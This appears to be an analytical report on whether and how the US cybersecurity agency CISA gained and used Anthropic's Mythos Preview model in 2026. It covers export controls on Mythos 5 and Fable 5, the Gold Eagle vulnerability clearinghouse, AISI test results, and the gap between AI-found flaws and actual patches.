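He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. By then the company had trained a new classifier that it said blocked, in over 99% of cases, the technique Amazon had reported. It also promised to give the government earlier access to powerful models, notify it quickly of serious ways around the company's safeguards, and take part in the vulnerability clearinghouse that became Gold Eagle.

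Some Mythos 5 users may have waited longer. On 30 June, Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government over access for the wider group of American and foreign partners in Project Glasswing.

| Date in 2026 | Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | CISA |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic launches both models | No reported access to any Mythos model |
| About 10 June | Both available | Receives Mythos Preview, according to one US official |
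| 12 June | Lutnick sends the order, and Anthropic disables both | No reported change |
| 17 June | Both disabled | Defense One reports full access to Mythos Preview |
| 26 June | Lutnick allows Mythos 5 for more than 100 institutions | Not publicly identified as one of them |
| 30 June | Lutnick withdraws the controls | No reported change |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 to the public | No reported change |
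| 6 July | Controls no longer in force | Reuters reports that CISA is using "Mythos", without giving the version |

### Did the order cover Mythos Preview?

Anthropic said on the day of the order that "all other Anthropic models" would be unaffected. Mythos Preview was one of those models.

The government's wording is less consistent. In the sentence that imposed the restriction, Lutnick referred to "the Mythos or Fable models", which could include Mythos Preview. But in the 26 June letter he referred to the "Claude Mythos 5 Model", and in his public statement on 30 June he named only Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. His letter to Anthropic that same day, quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), used the broad phrase again, so he seems to have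 meant it as shorthand for the two newer models.

Anthropic's conduct supports this reading. Cisco and Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity company, both confirmed that they still had Mythos Preview after the order, according to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*, which summarises a Bloomberg report. Anthropic faced possible criminal penalties, so leaving the model running would have been reckless if the company believed the order covered it.

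The Next Web included the US government among the roughly 200 organisations with Mythos Preview but did not name any agencies. It also reported that only "some" early users had kept the model and that Anthropic had not disclosed how it was deciding who would. Other users may have lost it.

The article describes only one organisation being excluded: ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency. Anthropic had invited ENISA to join Project Glasswing before the order, but the agency then learned that it would not get access. ENISA had apparently not started using Mythos Preview, so this is not a clear case of Anthropic withdrawing access from an existing user. It does suggest that Anthropic had become more cautious about foreign organisations, but that would not have been a reason to exclude CISA.

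Imprecise naming of the model has made the episode look more relevant to CISA than it was. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) leaves out the model's number, as does the Washington Examiner's headline about the partial return. A reader who knew only that CISA had "Mythos" could easily conclude that the agency lost access on 12 June and regained it two weeks later.

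### Did CISA lose access to anything?

The best evidence that CISA kept Mythos Preview is DiMolfetta's 17 June article. He wrote it after the order, which he mentioned, and still reported that CISA "now has" full access. But he did not report asking his sources whether the order had affected the agency, and their anonymity limits this evidence.

Parts of the NSA, however, lost access to Mythos 5, two people familiar with the matter told Defense One (*Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*, 2026). Being part of the US government therefore did not guarantee continued access to the newer model. One of the two said the NSA might still be able to use earlier versions under previous arrangements.

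The Economist's defence editor gave a slightly different account on X, citing a US official. He wrote that NSA teams who test the security of internal networks had lost "Mythos" because their authority to use it came through Project Glasswing. CISA may have received its model through the same programme, but that does not mean it lost access too. Cisco was one of Glasswing's launch partners and still had Mythos Preview, so organisations did not lose the older model just because they were members.

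#### The possible upgrade

CISA could have lost access to Mythos 5 if it had upgraded before the order. Anthropic had offered the new model to every Mythos Preview user from 9 June, so CISA had about two days to upgrade, if the US official's date is right.

CISA seems unlikely to have upgraded quickly. According to the same official, it still lacked clear parameters for using the model it had just received. Mythos 5 also came with a new condition that Anthropic would keep all users' traffic for 30 days to help detect misuse. A security agency would probably want to examine that condition before sending the model government code. Even if CISA did upgrade, it may have been able to return to Mythos Preview when Mythos 5 went offline.

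The order more likely stopped CISA from upgrading for a while and kept it on the older, more expensive model. The delay would have lasted two weeks if CISA was on Lutnick's list and longer if it was not. It would have mattered little if CISA was using free credits or had no plans to upgrade.

News reports do not say whether CISA was on the list of approved organisations. Anthropic said these organisations "operate and defend critical infrastructure" (Fatimah, 2026, *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model*). CISA loosely fits that description, but so do many companies.

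The 6 July Reuters report doesn't settle the question either. Two of its sources said CISA's audits had already found a large number of vulnerabilities. If the audits began before 26 June, CISA was probably using Mythos Preview, because Anthropic had disabled Mythos 5. But CISA could also have received Mythos 5 on 26 June and found many vulnerabilities in the next ten days.

### Was the government inconsistent?

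Officials defended the order as a quick response to a real danger. Benno Kass, a Commerce Department spokesman, told Semafor that the department had worked for two weeks to protect security and American leadership in AI. Axios reported that the administration also claimed Anthropic had not responded seriously when Amazon raised its concerns. Mayer Brown thought the public record gave officials a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but it found no precedent for using that worry to justify a worldwide rule covering every foreigner.

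More than a hundred technology and cybersecurity executives asked Lutnick and Cairncross to lift the restrictions. Cairncross was the National Cyber Director, and his office was supposed to be telling CISA how to use Mythos Preview. The executives wrote that the government had "taken the best models away from defenders", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*.

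Others objected to the lack of a settled process. Christopher Padilla, who ran export controls under President George W. Bush, warned of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking", Paubox reported. John Coleman of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free speech group, said nobody knew how the government had picked the approved companies, according to Hiru News. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its legal authority.

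The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) wrote that the administration had "veered wildly" on AI, and cited the order and its removal as an example. Within about a week, one part of the government received an Anthropic model and another forced the company's newest models offline. After the order, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that ending the Pentagon's contract with Anthropic had been "the right move".

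Giving CISA Mythos Preview was consistent with restricting exports of Mythos 5, because a government can use a powerful security tool itself while trying to keep foreigners from getting it.

Criticism of how officials carried out the policy is more persuasive. Anthropic had launched Mythos 5 "in collaboration with the US government" only three days before the order, and said it had worked with the government for weeks to test Fable 5's safeguards. The order then cut off parts of the NSA from the model, which the administration presumably did not intend.

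Wider consultation might have caught that problem. Kessler told the House committee that the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary export licence applications, but do not have to approve an is-informed letter. No public account indicates whether Commerce consulted CISA or the Department of Homeland Security before Lutnick sent the letter.

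## What has CISA done with the model since?

Three unnamed people told Reuters in July 2026 that CISA had used a Mythos model to search government source code for flaws. In October a CISA official said publicly that his team had used a frontier model but did not name it. CISA also helps run Gold Eagle, the federal clearinghouse for AI-found vulnerabilities, which a White House official said would use Mythos.

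The evidence varies in how directly it concerns CISA and Mythos Preview:

| Date in 2026 | Evidence | Does it concern CISA's own use of AI? | Does it concern Mythos Preview? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 July | Three unnamed people describe scans of government code | Yes | Possibly, but the report gives no version of Mythos |
| 14 July | An unnamed White House official says Gold Eagle will use Mythos | Not specifically, since several departments take part | Possibly, but again with no version |
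| 14 August | CISA describes Gold Eagle's software | Only in sorting vulnerability reports | No |
| 28 October | A named CISA official says his team used a frontier model | Yes | Unknown |
| 30 November | CISA warns about attackers who use AI agents | No | No |

### The July report on code scanning

Reuters reported that CISA was scanning source code repositories for bugs that spies or criminals could use. One of the three sources said the Attack Surface Evaluation team was doing the work. The team assesses digital security and runs hacking exercises across the government.

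Two of the sources said the team had already found many vulnerabilities, but they gave no details. Reuters could not establish how much code the team had examined, what kinds of flaws it had found or how serious they were.

This is the most direct evidence that CISA used a Mythos model, because the June reports covered only access. The claim about results is much weaker, because "a large number" could mean dozens or thousands. The sources also did not say whether anyone had confirmed the findings, so the total might include false alarms and duplicates.

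The work also differs from the plan officials were discussing in June, when Kelley reported that CISA might use Mythos to scan other agencies' networks. Reading code in a repository would have been a safer place to start because it does not disturb a running service.

It is unclear whose code the team scanned. It could have been CISA's own code, code that other agencies have published, or their private code, which CISA would have needed some way to obtain.

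### Gold Eagle

The White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for AI cyber threats, on 14 July, six weeks after President Trump ordered officials to create it. According to CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*, the Treasury manages it with contributions from CISA and the Defense Department. Wiley Rein describes all three as managers in its September guide to the clearinghouse.

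Officials have used the name for two different things. In July, the White House used it for the whole joint effort to find and fix vulnerabilities. On 14 August, CISA used it for "a software capability" that takes in reports, checks them and removes duplicates, according to an agency fact sheet quoted in Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026). Some August articles therefore describe a launch that seems to have happened a month earlier.

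#### From report to patch

Suppose two companies use AI models to examine the same open-source library, a piece of shared code that many programs rely on, and both find the same flaw. Officials' descriptions suggest that Gold Eagle would handle it roughly like this:

1. The companies report the flaw through the VINCE disclosure platform. Cybersecurity Dive reported that anyone can submit a report. Nobody has to, because participation is voluntary, as The National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* notes.
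2. Gold Eagle checks that the flaw is real and merges the two reports.
3. If the report meets CISA's requirements for coordinated disclosure, it becomes a case in VINCE, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*. Coordinated disclosure normally means telling the developer privately and withholding the details until a fix is ready.
4. Engineers from government and industry decide how urgent the flaw is and work on a fix. A senior White House official said they would try to limit the risk to the companies that install it, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*.
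5. Federal agencies and private companies receive the patch or other instructions for protecting their systems. CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process* sets the goal that the agency, the developer and whoever reported the flaw should all publish at the same time.

The second step matters most to open-source developers, many of whom are volunteers. They have complained of receiving too many AI-generated bug reports, some of them accurate. In this example, the library's developers would receive one confirmed report instead of two unconfirmed ones.

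Accounts differ slightly on whether VINCE or Gold Eagle first sorts the reports. Paul Ruggiero of the Software Engineering Institute, which runs VINCE, told Cybersecurity Dive that VINCE would take in reports, use AI to analyse and rank them, and then pass them to the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), the institute's team for handling vulnerabilities. CISA says Gold Eagle sorts the reports before any case exists in VINCE. The difference may be only in labelling, because GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* describes Gold Eagle as working within VINCE.

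In its guidance, CISA tells people reporting flaws to keep using VINCE for "traditional vulnerability disclosure" and presents Gold Eagle as an additional channel for flaws found by AI. The law firm Steptoe wrote that Gold Eagle's role alongside the older systems was still developing.

At the launch, the White House said Gold Eagle had already begun to receive and rank vulnerabilities, but the senior official told reporters that its administrators were still building a way to distribute them without leaks.

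#### What CISA contributes

CISA already had a coordinated disclosure programme, which covers industrial control systems and medical devices as well as ordinary computers. According to CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program*, the law gives the agency broad authority to receive information about vulnerabilities relating to critical infrastructure. The Treasury has no comparable experience with this work.

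The agency also has experience with large software repairs. In 2021, attackers exploited a flaw in Log4j, an open-source tool hidden inside many commercial products. CISA and private companies needed months to find and fix the affected software.

CISA said in August that it would "adapt and create new tooling" for VINCE as the number of AI-found vulnerabilities grew. It may get no new money for this, since the White House said Gold Eagle would rely on the government's existing authorities and resources.

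Most of this work is handling flaws that other people have found. CISA does not need Mythos Preview for that, and public accounts do not identify the AI that sorts the incoming reports. Gold Eagle could therefore process thousands of reports without CISA using Mythos.

#### Would Gold Eagle use Mythos?

On the day of the launch, the senior White House official said that closed-source models (those the public cannot download), including Mythos, would be used to discover vulnerabilities. CyberScoop and The Record both reported the remark, but from the same press call, so their articles do not corroborate each other.

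The official did not say who would run the model. CISA or the NSA could do it, or Anthropic or another company could run the scans and submit the results. The administration did not name the companies taking part, although Anthropic had said it would join.

This is better evidence of White House policy than of anything CISA did. In April, OMB insisted that it was not giving agencies access to Mythos, but by July an official was telling reporters that a federal project would use it.

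#### Doubts about the design

Security experts interviewed by Cybersecurity Dive in August disagreed about whether the government needed Gold Eagle. Alex Stamos, chief security officer of the software security company Corridor, thought private companies were already doing the job well. He added that Congress had given CISA the task of raising awareness of vulnerabilities, and that the administration should restaff the agency instead of building something new under the Treasury.

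Several industry projects do similar work, including the Linux Foundation's Akrites and Athena, which is run by the software security company Chainguard. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, expected most people to keep reporting flaws directly to the developers and to turn to Gold Eagle only when a problem needed national coordination. Lorenc has an interest in Athena's success, but he also saw an important role for the government in telling people about vulnerabilities and what to do about them.

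Katie Moussouris, who heads Luta Security, was more sympathetic to the idea. She said a clearinghouse that confirmed findings, removed duplicates and sent fixes to everyone affected would have real value "if it is executed well". But she said CERT/CC did not have enough funded analysts for a programme of this size. Cybersecurity Dive warned that reports could wait weeks or months for review.

AI can relieve some of that pressure by sorting reports, but analysts may still have to contact developers and settle disagreements about a flaw. Lorenc thought checking reports had become less of a problem because organisations using Mythos and similar models had learned to separate real flaws from false ones.

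Moussouris also warned that a central store of unpatched vulnerabilities would attract hackers, who could break into one database instead of more than a thousand separate projects. She doubted that Gold Eagle could stop researchers from scanning the same software twice, since many of them would never join. She thought it was more likely to succeed at coordinating the government's own scans.

That last suggestion is directly relevant to CISA, whose staff were reportedly scanning government code with Mythos by late August. By then, the Agriculture Department had also said it was starting its own pilot. If both agencies examined the same software, coordination could save them time and money. Public accounts don't indicate whether Gold Eagle has coordinated their work.

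The choice of the Treasury to lead also drew objections. Large banks were among the first companies to use Mythos, which helps explain the choice. But Moussouris said researchers and software companies had spent decades building trust with CERT/CC and CISA. The National Law Review expected an early emphasis on financial institutions, based on the Treasury's public statements.

#### Legal protection for companies

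Gold Eagle depends on companies being willing to tell the government about flaws, including some that have no fix yet. Shane Barney, a former security chief at U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services, told GovCIO Media & Research that there was little detail about how the government would protect companies that did so. He wanted Congress to add stronger safeguards.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (also abbreviated CISA) offers some protection by shielding companies from certain lawsuits and antitrust claims when they share information about cyber threats and defences. The act was due to expire on 30 September 2026, and the senior White House official said in July that Gold Eagle would be "fundamentally challenged" unless Congress renewed it. Wiley Rein suggested that contracts with participants might offer some protection if the act lapsed.

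The deadline did not end the project. In late October a CISA official was still describing preparations for a much larger volume of reports.

### Gazlay's statement in October

That official was Jay Gazlay, CISA's acting associate director for vulnerability management. He spoke on 28 October at a government technology summit held by the software company Red Hat. MeriTalk reported that he said "our team took a frontier model" and used it to examine something very widely used. The team found that a flaw thought to be relatively minor could have much more serious consequences.

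Gazlay's statement is stronger evidence than the July report was that CISA staff have used a frontier model to study vulnerabilities, because he spoke publicly and under his own name. It is weaker evidence about Mythos Preview, because he may have meant that model, one of its successors or a competitor's product, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

Gazlay's remark probably does not describe the work Reuters reported either. He mentioned something "we all use", which sounds more like a common commercial or open-source product than an agency's own code. "Our team" most naturally means his vulnerability management staff, not the Attack Surface Evaluation team. If so, at least two groups at CISA have worked with advanced models.

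MeriTalk did not report when the test took place, whether the developer had fixed the flaw or whether the team regularly did this kind of work. The one result Gazlay described could have come from a single experiment.

He also said that nearly all the software he had seen contained a tremendous number of vulnerabilities, except formally verified software, whose developers have proved mathematically that it behaves as specified. If he is right, the "large number" of flaws that CISA found in government code, according to the July report, is unsurprising and does not show that the code was unusually bad or that Mythos performed unusually well.

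Gazlay also said Gold Eagle was preparing to handle hundreds of thousands of cases, with an AI system to sort incoming reports. The figure is the number of cases its organisers expected, not the number they had received.

### Other statements by CISA

CISA's other public comments on AI since July have mostly been advice to defenders. At the Black Hat security conference in August, Andersen, the acting director, called for "ruthless prioritization" as AI systems found vulnerabilities faster than organisations could fix them. Wiley Rein's summary of his remarks does not mention the agency's own use of a model.

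On 30 November, CISA warned that attackers were using AI agents against federal agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure. CISA had responded to "numerous incidents", according to MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*, but did not say how many or which federal agencies were affected. The attackers were exploiting the same kinds of vulnerability as before, but faster and against more targets.

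MeriTalk's account does not mention CISA using Mythos or another model to respond to these attacks. This is only weak evidence that the agency was not using one, because such alerts are meant to tell other organisations how to protect themselves, and CISA would have little reason to describe its own tools in them.

### Missing details

Neither the sources who spoke to Reuters nor the CISA officials quoted since July have said how many vulnerabilities the agency has found with Mythos. A total would mean little without the amount of code examined, the share of findings that people had confirmed, and the number that CISA already knew about.

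They also haven't said how many of the flaws agencies have fixed. The White House likewise gave no figures for reports, confirmed flaws or patches when it announced in July that Gold Eagle was receiving and ranking vulnerabilities. Moussouris urged the government to record a baseline at the start, because without one nobody would be able to tell whether the project had helped.

CISA could publish totals without revealing which flaws remain unpatched, as Anthropic did in June for Project Glasswing's first members. A total for one small agency might still reveal more than a total for the whole government.

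The cost of CISA's work with Mythos is also unknown. At Anthropic's published price for Mythos Preview, having the model read ten million tokens of code once would cost $250. A thorough search would cost more, because the model may reread the code many times and each output token costs five times as much as an input token. CISA would also have to pay the people who check the results.

Any rules for the July scans also remain unpublished, and Gazlay did not say who had approved his team's test or what limits applied to it.

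Some of this information could appear in contract records, the department's inventory of its AI systems and inspector general reports. CISA's own plans may provide more. On 26 October the agency released a four-year strategy whose objectives include the secure adoption of AI, according to *What CISA’s new cyber strategy means for how you ship software*, a blog post by GitLab, which sells software tools to the government. CISA gave itself 180 days, until late April 2027, to publish an implementation plan, and a year to report on its progress.

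## How much can access to the model help CISA?

Mythos Preview can help CISA find software flaws faster. In tests in spring 2026, the model completed tasks that take specialists many hours, and companies that used it on their own software reported large gains. But people then have to confirm each finding, judge how serious it is, tell the software's owner and get a fix installed. Anthropic's public records show large backlogs at these later steps, where CISA's loss of staff matters most.

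### What the tests measured

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, tested Mythos Preview in April with two kinds of exercise. In the first, called capture the flag, a model must break into a target system and retrieve hidden text. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

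These exercises test one skill at a time, so AISI also built a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones". An attacker must complete 32 steps to take it over, which AISI estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32. It did so in three of its ten attempts, and completed an average of 22 steps per attempt. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

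Mythos Preview could not complete a second simulation, which focused on industrial control systems. It got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the failure reveals little about its skill with industrial equipment.

AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished the first simulation in six of ten attempts and the second in three of ten, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the first in three of ten, the same as Mythos Preview in April. It is unclear which version CISA received, and any lead the model gave its users over people with other models probably did not last long.

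Both simulated networks were easier to attack than most real ones. They had no human defenders or defensive software, and the model started with network access and was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems, but AISI could not say how it would perform against well-defended ones.

The simulations also tested the model's ability to attack networks, which is only part of what CISA needs. The agency's Attack Surface Evaluation team could use that ability in its hacking exercises. But success at taking over a network is weak evidence of how accurately the model reads an agency's source code or whether it can fix the flaws it finds.

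Anthropic's own tests included CyberGym, a benchmark based on flaws in real software. Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and Opus 4.6 scored 66.6%, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*.

### What the first users found

Anthropic reported on 22 May that most of Project Glasswing's roughly 50 initial partners had each found hundreds of serious flaws in their own software within a month. Several said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, found 2,000 bugs and rated 400 of them high or critical. Its team thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers.

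Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Opus 4.6. This is a more useful comparison because CISA did not need Mythos Preview to start using AI. Anthropic acknowledged that many publicly available models could already find large numbers of flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones. The benefit of access is therefore the additional flaws that Mythos Preview would find. Mozilla's results suggest that there could be many, although its engineers may also have searched harder the second time.

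By October the reported totals were much larger. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reported that Glasswing partners had found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. Anthropic called this an undercount because it came from a survey of a limited number of partners. CNA did not say how many of the flaws the partners had fixed.

### From a finding to a fix

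Outsiders can see little of what Glasswing partners do with their findings. They can see more of Anthropic's own search of open-source software, which Anthropic (2026) tracks on a public dashboard. By 2 November, the counts were:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates produced by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
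| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by the maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched by the maintainers | 629 |

The later rows are not all subsets of the earlier ones, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an outside review.

#### Validating

The first figure counts candidates, not confirmed vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected flaw that a model reported, before anyone checked it. The outside firms had reviewed about 17% of the candidates and confirmed 94.2% of those. They counted a finding as valid even if somebody had already reported it or the maintainers were unlikely to fix it.

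Maintainers have had mixed experiences. Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) quotes Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, which supports a widely used encryption library. He said Anthropic's reports were as good as those from people and sometimes better. A report with a working demonstration was especially useful because an engineer could confirm it right away.

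According to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the maintainers of curl, a tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low in severity and had yet to assess nine.

This conflicts less with the 94.2% figure than it might seem to. The outside firms check whether a bug is real, but a project's maintainers also decide whether it matters for security in the way people use their software. The maintainers may also have received reports that no firm had reviewed. CISA would face the same problem with government code, because the agency that runs a program may be the only one that knows whether an attacker could reach the faulty part.

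#### Ranking

Mythos Preview tends to overrate the severity of its findings. By May, reviewers had checked 1,752 findings in open-source software that the model had rated high or critical. They confirmed 90.6% as real but only 62.4% as high or critical.

In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, found a larger gap in September. Of the findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude put 91.5% in the top two categories and the maintainers put 51.3%. He thought better instructions from a specialist might make the model's ratings much more accurate.

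CISA cannot set a deadline based only on such a rating. Its June directive sets deadlines partly by whether the affected system is exposed to the internet, which the model cannot determine from source code alone.

#### Notifying the owner

Reviewers have confirmed many flaws that Anthropic has not yet reported, and the company attributes the delay to limited capacity. In its May update, it said some maintainers had asked it to slow down because they needed more time to design patches.

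Delay wastes effort too. Garrity found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. Anthropic also discovered that many of its reported findings duplicated its other findings, and lowered its totals in November.

To speed up reporting, Anthropic launched a free scanning service in October that sends findings no human has reviewed to maintainers who sign up. The maintainers then have to check the findings themselves. If CISA sent unchecked findings to agencies, their security teams would have to do the same.

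#### Patching

In its November review of Anthropic's public ledger, VulnCheck counted 217 findings marked as fixed. Maintainers had received another 4,866 findings, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). That would mean maintainers had fixed about 4% of the findings Anthropic had reported to them.

Anthropic's dashboard count of 629 would put the share at about 12%. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Glasswing* that the dashboard includes every fix Anthropic knows maintainers have released, even if they never replied to the report, whereas VulnCheck relied on the status in the ledger.

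The trend also depends on which count is used. VulnCheck wrote that Anthropic had recorded only 15 more fixes since September, but the dashboard figure rose from 421 to 629 over about the same period. Cornelißen noted that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and that it ended its article by promoting its products.

Even 12% is low, but many of the reports were recent. Anthropic also said patches take a long time to create and called them a "lagging indicator" of progress. In May it said serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but that figure presumably covers only flaws that maintainers had already fixed.

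#### Checking the fix

Anthropic's figures do not show how many users have installed the patches. CISA is better placed to find out, at least for federal agencies, because it already scans their internet-facing systems. An ordinary scanner can usually detect a missing patch.

But the agencies need to know what technology they own. CISA's Jay Gazlay urged them in October to keep complete inventories of it and to require suppliers to list the components in their software, MeriTalk reported.

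### Do these figures apply to CISA?

Anthropic's figures describe open-source software, much of which volunteers maintain. Paid staff or contractors maintain government code, so agencies might fix flaws more quickly. Some evidence for this comes from Anthropic's business customers, who used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Anthropic said they were fast largely because they were fixing their own code.

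Agencies could also be slower than those customers, especially if a system is old or its contractor no longer works on it. CISA has figures that would settle this but has not published them.

The dashboard cannot isolate Mythos Preview's contribution either, because it combines that model's findings with those of other Claude models. A low share of fixes does not show that the model performs badly, because maintainers can be slow to fix even a flaw that the model described perfectly.

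### Does CISA need more findings?

Officials and others close to the work have warned against expecting too much. Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, told reporters in June that "nothing's a magic wand" for fixing vulnerabilities, Kelley reported. He said agencies and companies also had to deal with neglected older systems, and that using AI would involve "a training curve".

Similarly, a source told Defense One that month that access was no "silver bullet" because agencies would still have to confirm the flaws and decide how to respond.

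Gazlay went further in October, saying that "most vulnerabilities can be safely ignored". He wanted agencies to concentrate on internet-facing systems and on flaws that attackers had demonstrably exploited, and said he needed to see proof before telling anybody to act.

Data on attacks supports him. Attackers exploit roughly 1.4% of recorded flaws, according to VulnCheck figures reported in November by the French technology site Clubic. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 flaws credited to Anthropic, or 0.45%.

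The lower figure may mean that Claude finds flaws of little use to attackers, as VulnCheck suggested. But attackers have had less time to use these flaws, and some victims may not know they were attacked. A defender who gets a flaw fixed before attackers find it also prevents the attacks that would have made the finding look important.

Gazlay's example complicates his advice. His team used a frontier model to show that an apparently minor flaw was serious, and an agency might have ignored that flaw. This suggests CISA could use Mythos Preview to test which known flaws are dangerous, as well as to look for new ones.

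Gregory Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, saw similar potential in April. According to CyberScoop, he thought a model could work through the public catalogue of known flaws much faster than a human analyst. An agency that already knows of more flaws than it can fix could benefit more from help ranking them than from a longer list.

### Attackers are getting faster

CISA's 30 November alert about attackers using AI agents against federal agencies and others strengthened the case for using AI in defence. IBTimes UK's *CIA Hack Linked to AI Tool the FBI Warned About* (2026) reported that the FBI had seen such attackers go from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. CISA's shortest patching deadline is three days, so agencies need to close weaknesses before an attack begins.

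But finding new flaws would not have stopped most of these attacks, which exploited familiar vulnerabilities, as MeriTalk reported. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) found that attackers mostly used basic weaknesses such as leaked passwords and badly configured systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*.

An agency can follow CISA's advice to organisations without using Mythos Preview. CISA advised them to put fewer systems on the internet, patch the most dangerous flaws first, strengthen logins and divide networks so that an intruder cannot move around freely. It also recommended better monitoring and regular practice in responding to attacks.

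The model could still help against these attackers if CISA used it to look for the same basic weaknesses. AISI's results suggest it is good at exploiting poorly defended networks. Having CISA scan agencies' internet-facing systems, as officials discussed in June, would therefore fit the November threat better than the source code audits Reuters described in July.

One argument for the audits is that CISA could find flaws in software that agencies wrote for themselves, which Glasswing partners are unlikely to examine. Cheap AI agents let attackers examine obscure targets that once were not worth a skilled person's time, according to Florian Roth of the security company Nextron Systems in Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026). Agencies can therefore no longer count on attackers overlooking this software.

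Roth also pointed out that an alert can arrive in seconds, but the decision to take a system offline can take an hour. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, said the hardest problems for defenders are organisational, such as approvals that still need a person's signature and purchasing processes too slow to bring in a new defence within two to four weeks. CISA waited about nine weeks for Mythos Preview.

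The NCSC expects AI to eventually become the best defence against automated attacks, but said AI defence programmes would take time to mature. Until then, it wants organisations to put basic security first.

### Can the model make up for lost staff?

Mythos Preview can do some of the work of the staff CISA lost. It can search far more code than a small team could read, and Barbaccia expected it to "uplevel people" and make a novice more efficient. Anthropic has also given qualifying security teams software that uses a model to sort its own findings and draft reports on them.

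A model that finds flaws quickly also creates work for the people who check them. Suppose CISA's team received 1,000 findings that the model rated high or critical. At the rates Anthropic reported in May, about 906 would be real and 624 would deserve that rating. If a specialist needed four hours to reproduce and assess each finding, the checking alone would take 4,000 hours, about a year of full-time work for two people. The four-hour figure is an assumption, and working demonstrations like those Arapov praised could shorten the job considerably.

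Anthropic, which built the model, hired six outside firms to do this checking and still fell behind. CISA would have to pay contractors, use its remaining specialists or leave more of it to the agencies.

Other parts of the lost capacity are harder to replace, such as persuading an agency to take a service offline, settling a disagreement with a software company or deciding who may know about an unpatched flaw. These jobs depend on authority and trust, and CISA lost many of the senior people who had both.

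A small team can limit the burden by running fewer searches and checking every result before passing it on. Cornelißen's own AI-assisted project, which works this way, reported 120 findings to 15 open-source projects, whose maintainers had fixed 80% of the findings by November. He has an interest in making the project look good, and the sample is tiny. Still, CISA could do the same by starting with the internet-facing systems that matter most and searching only as much code as agencies have the staff to repair.
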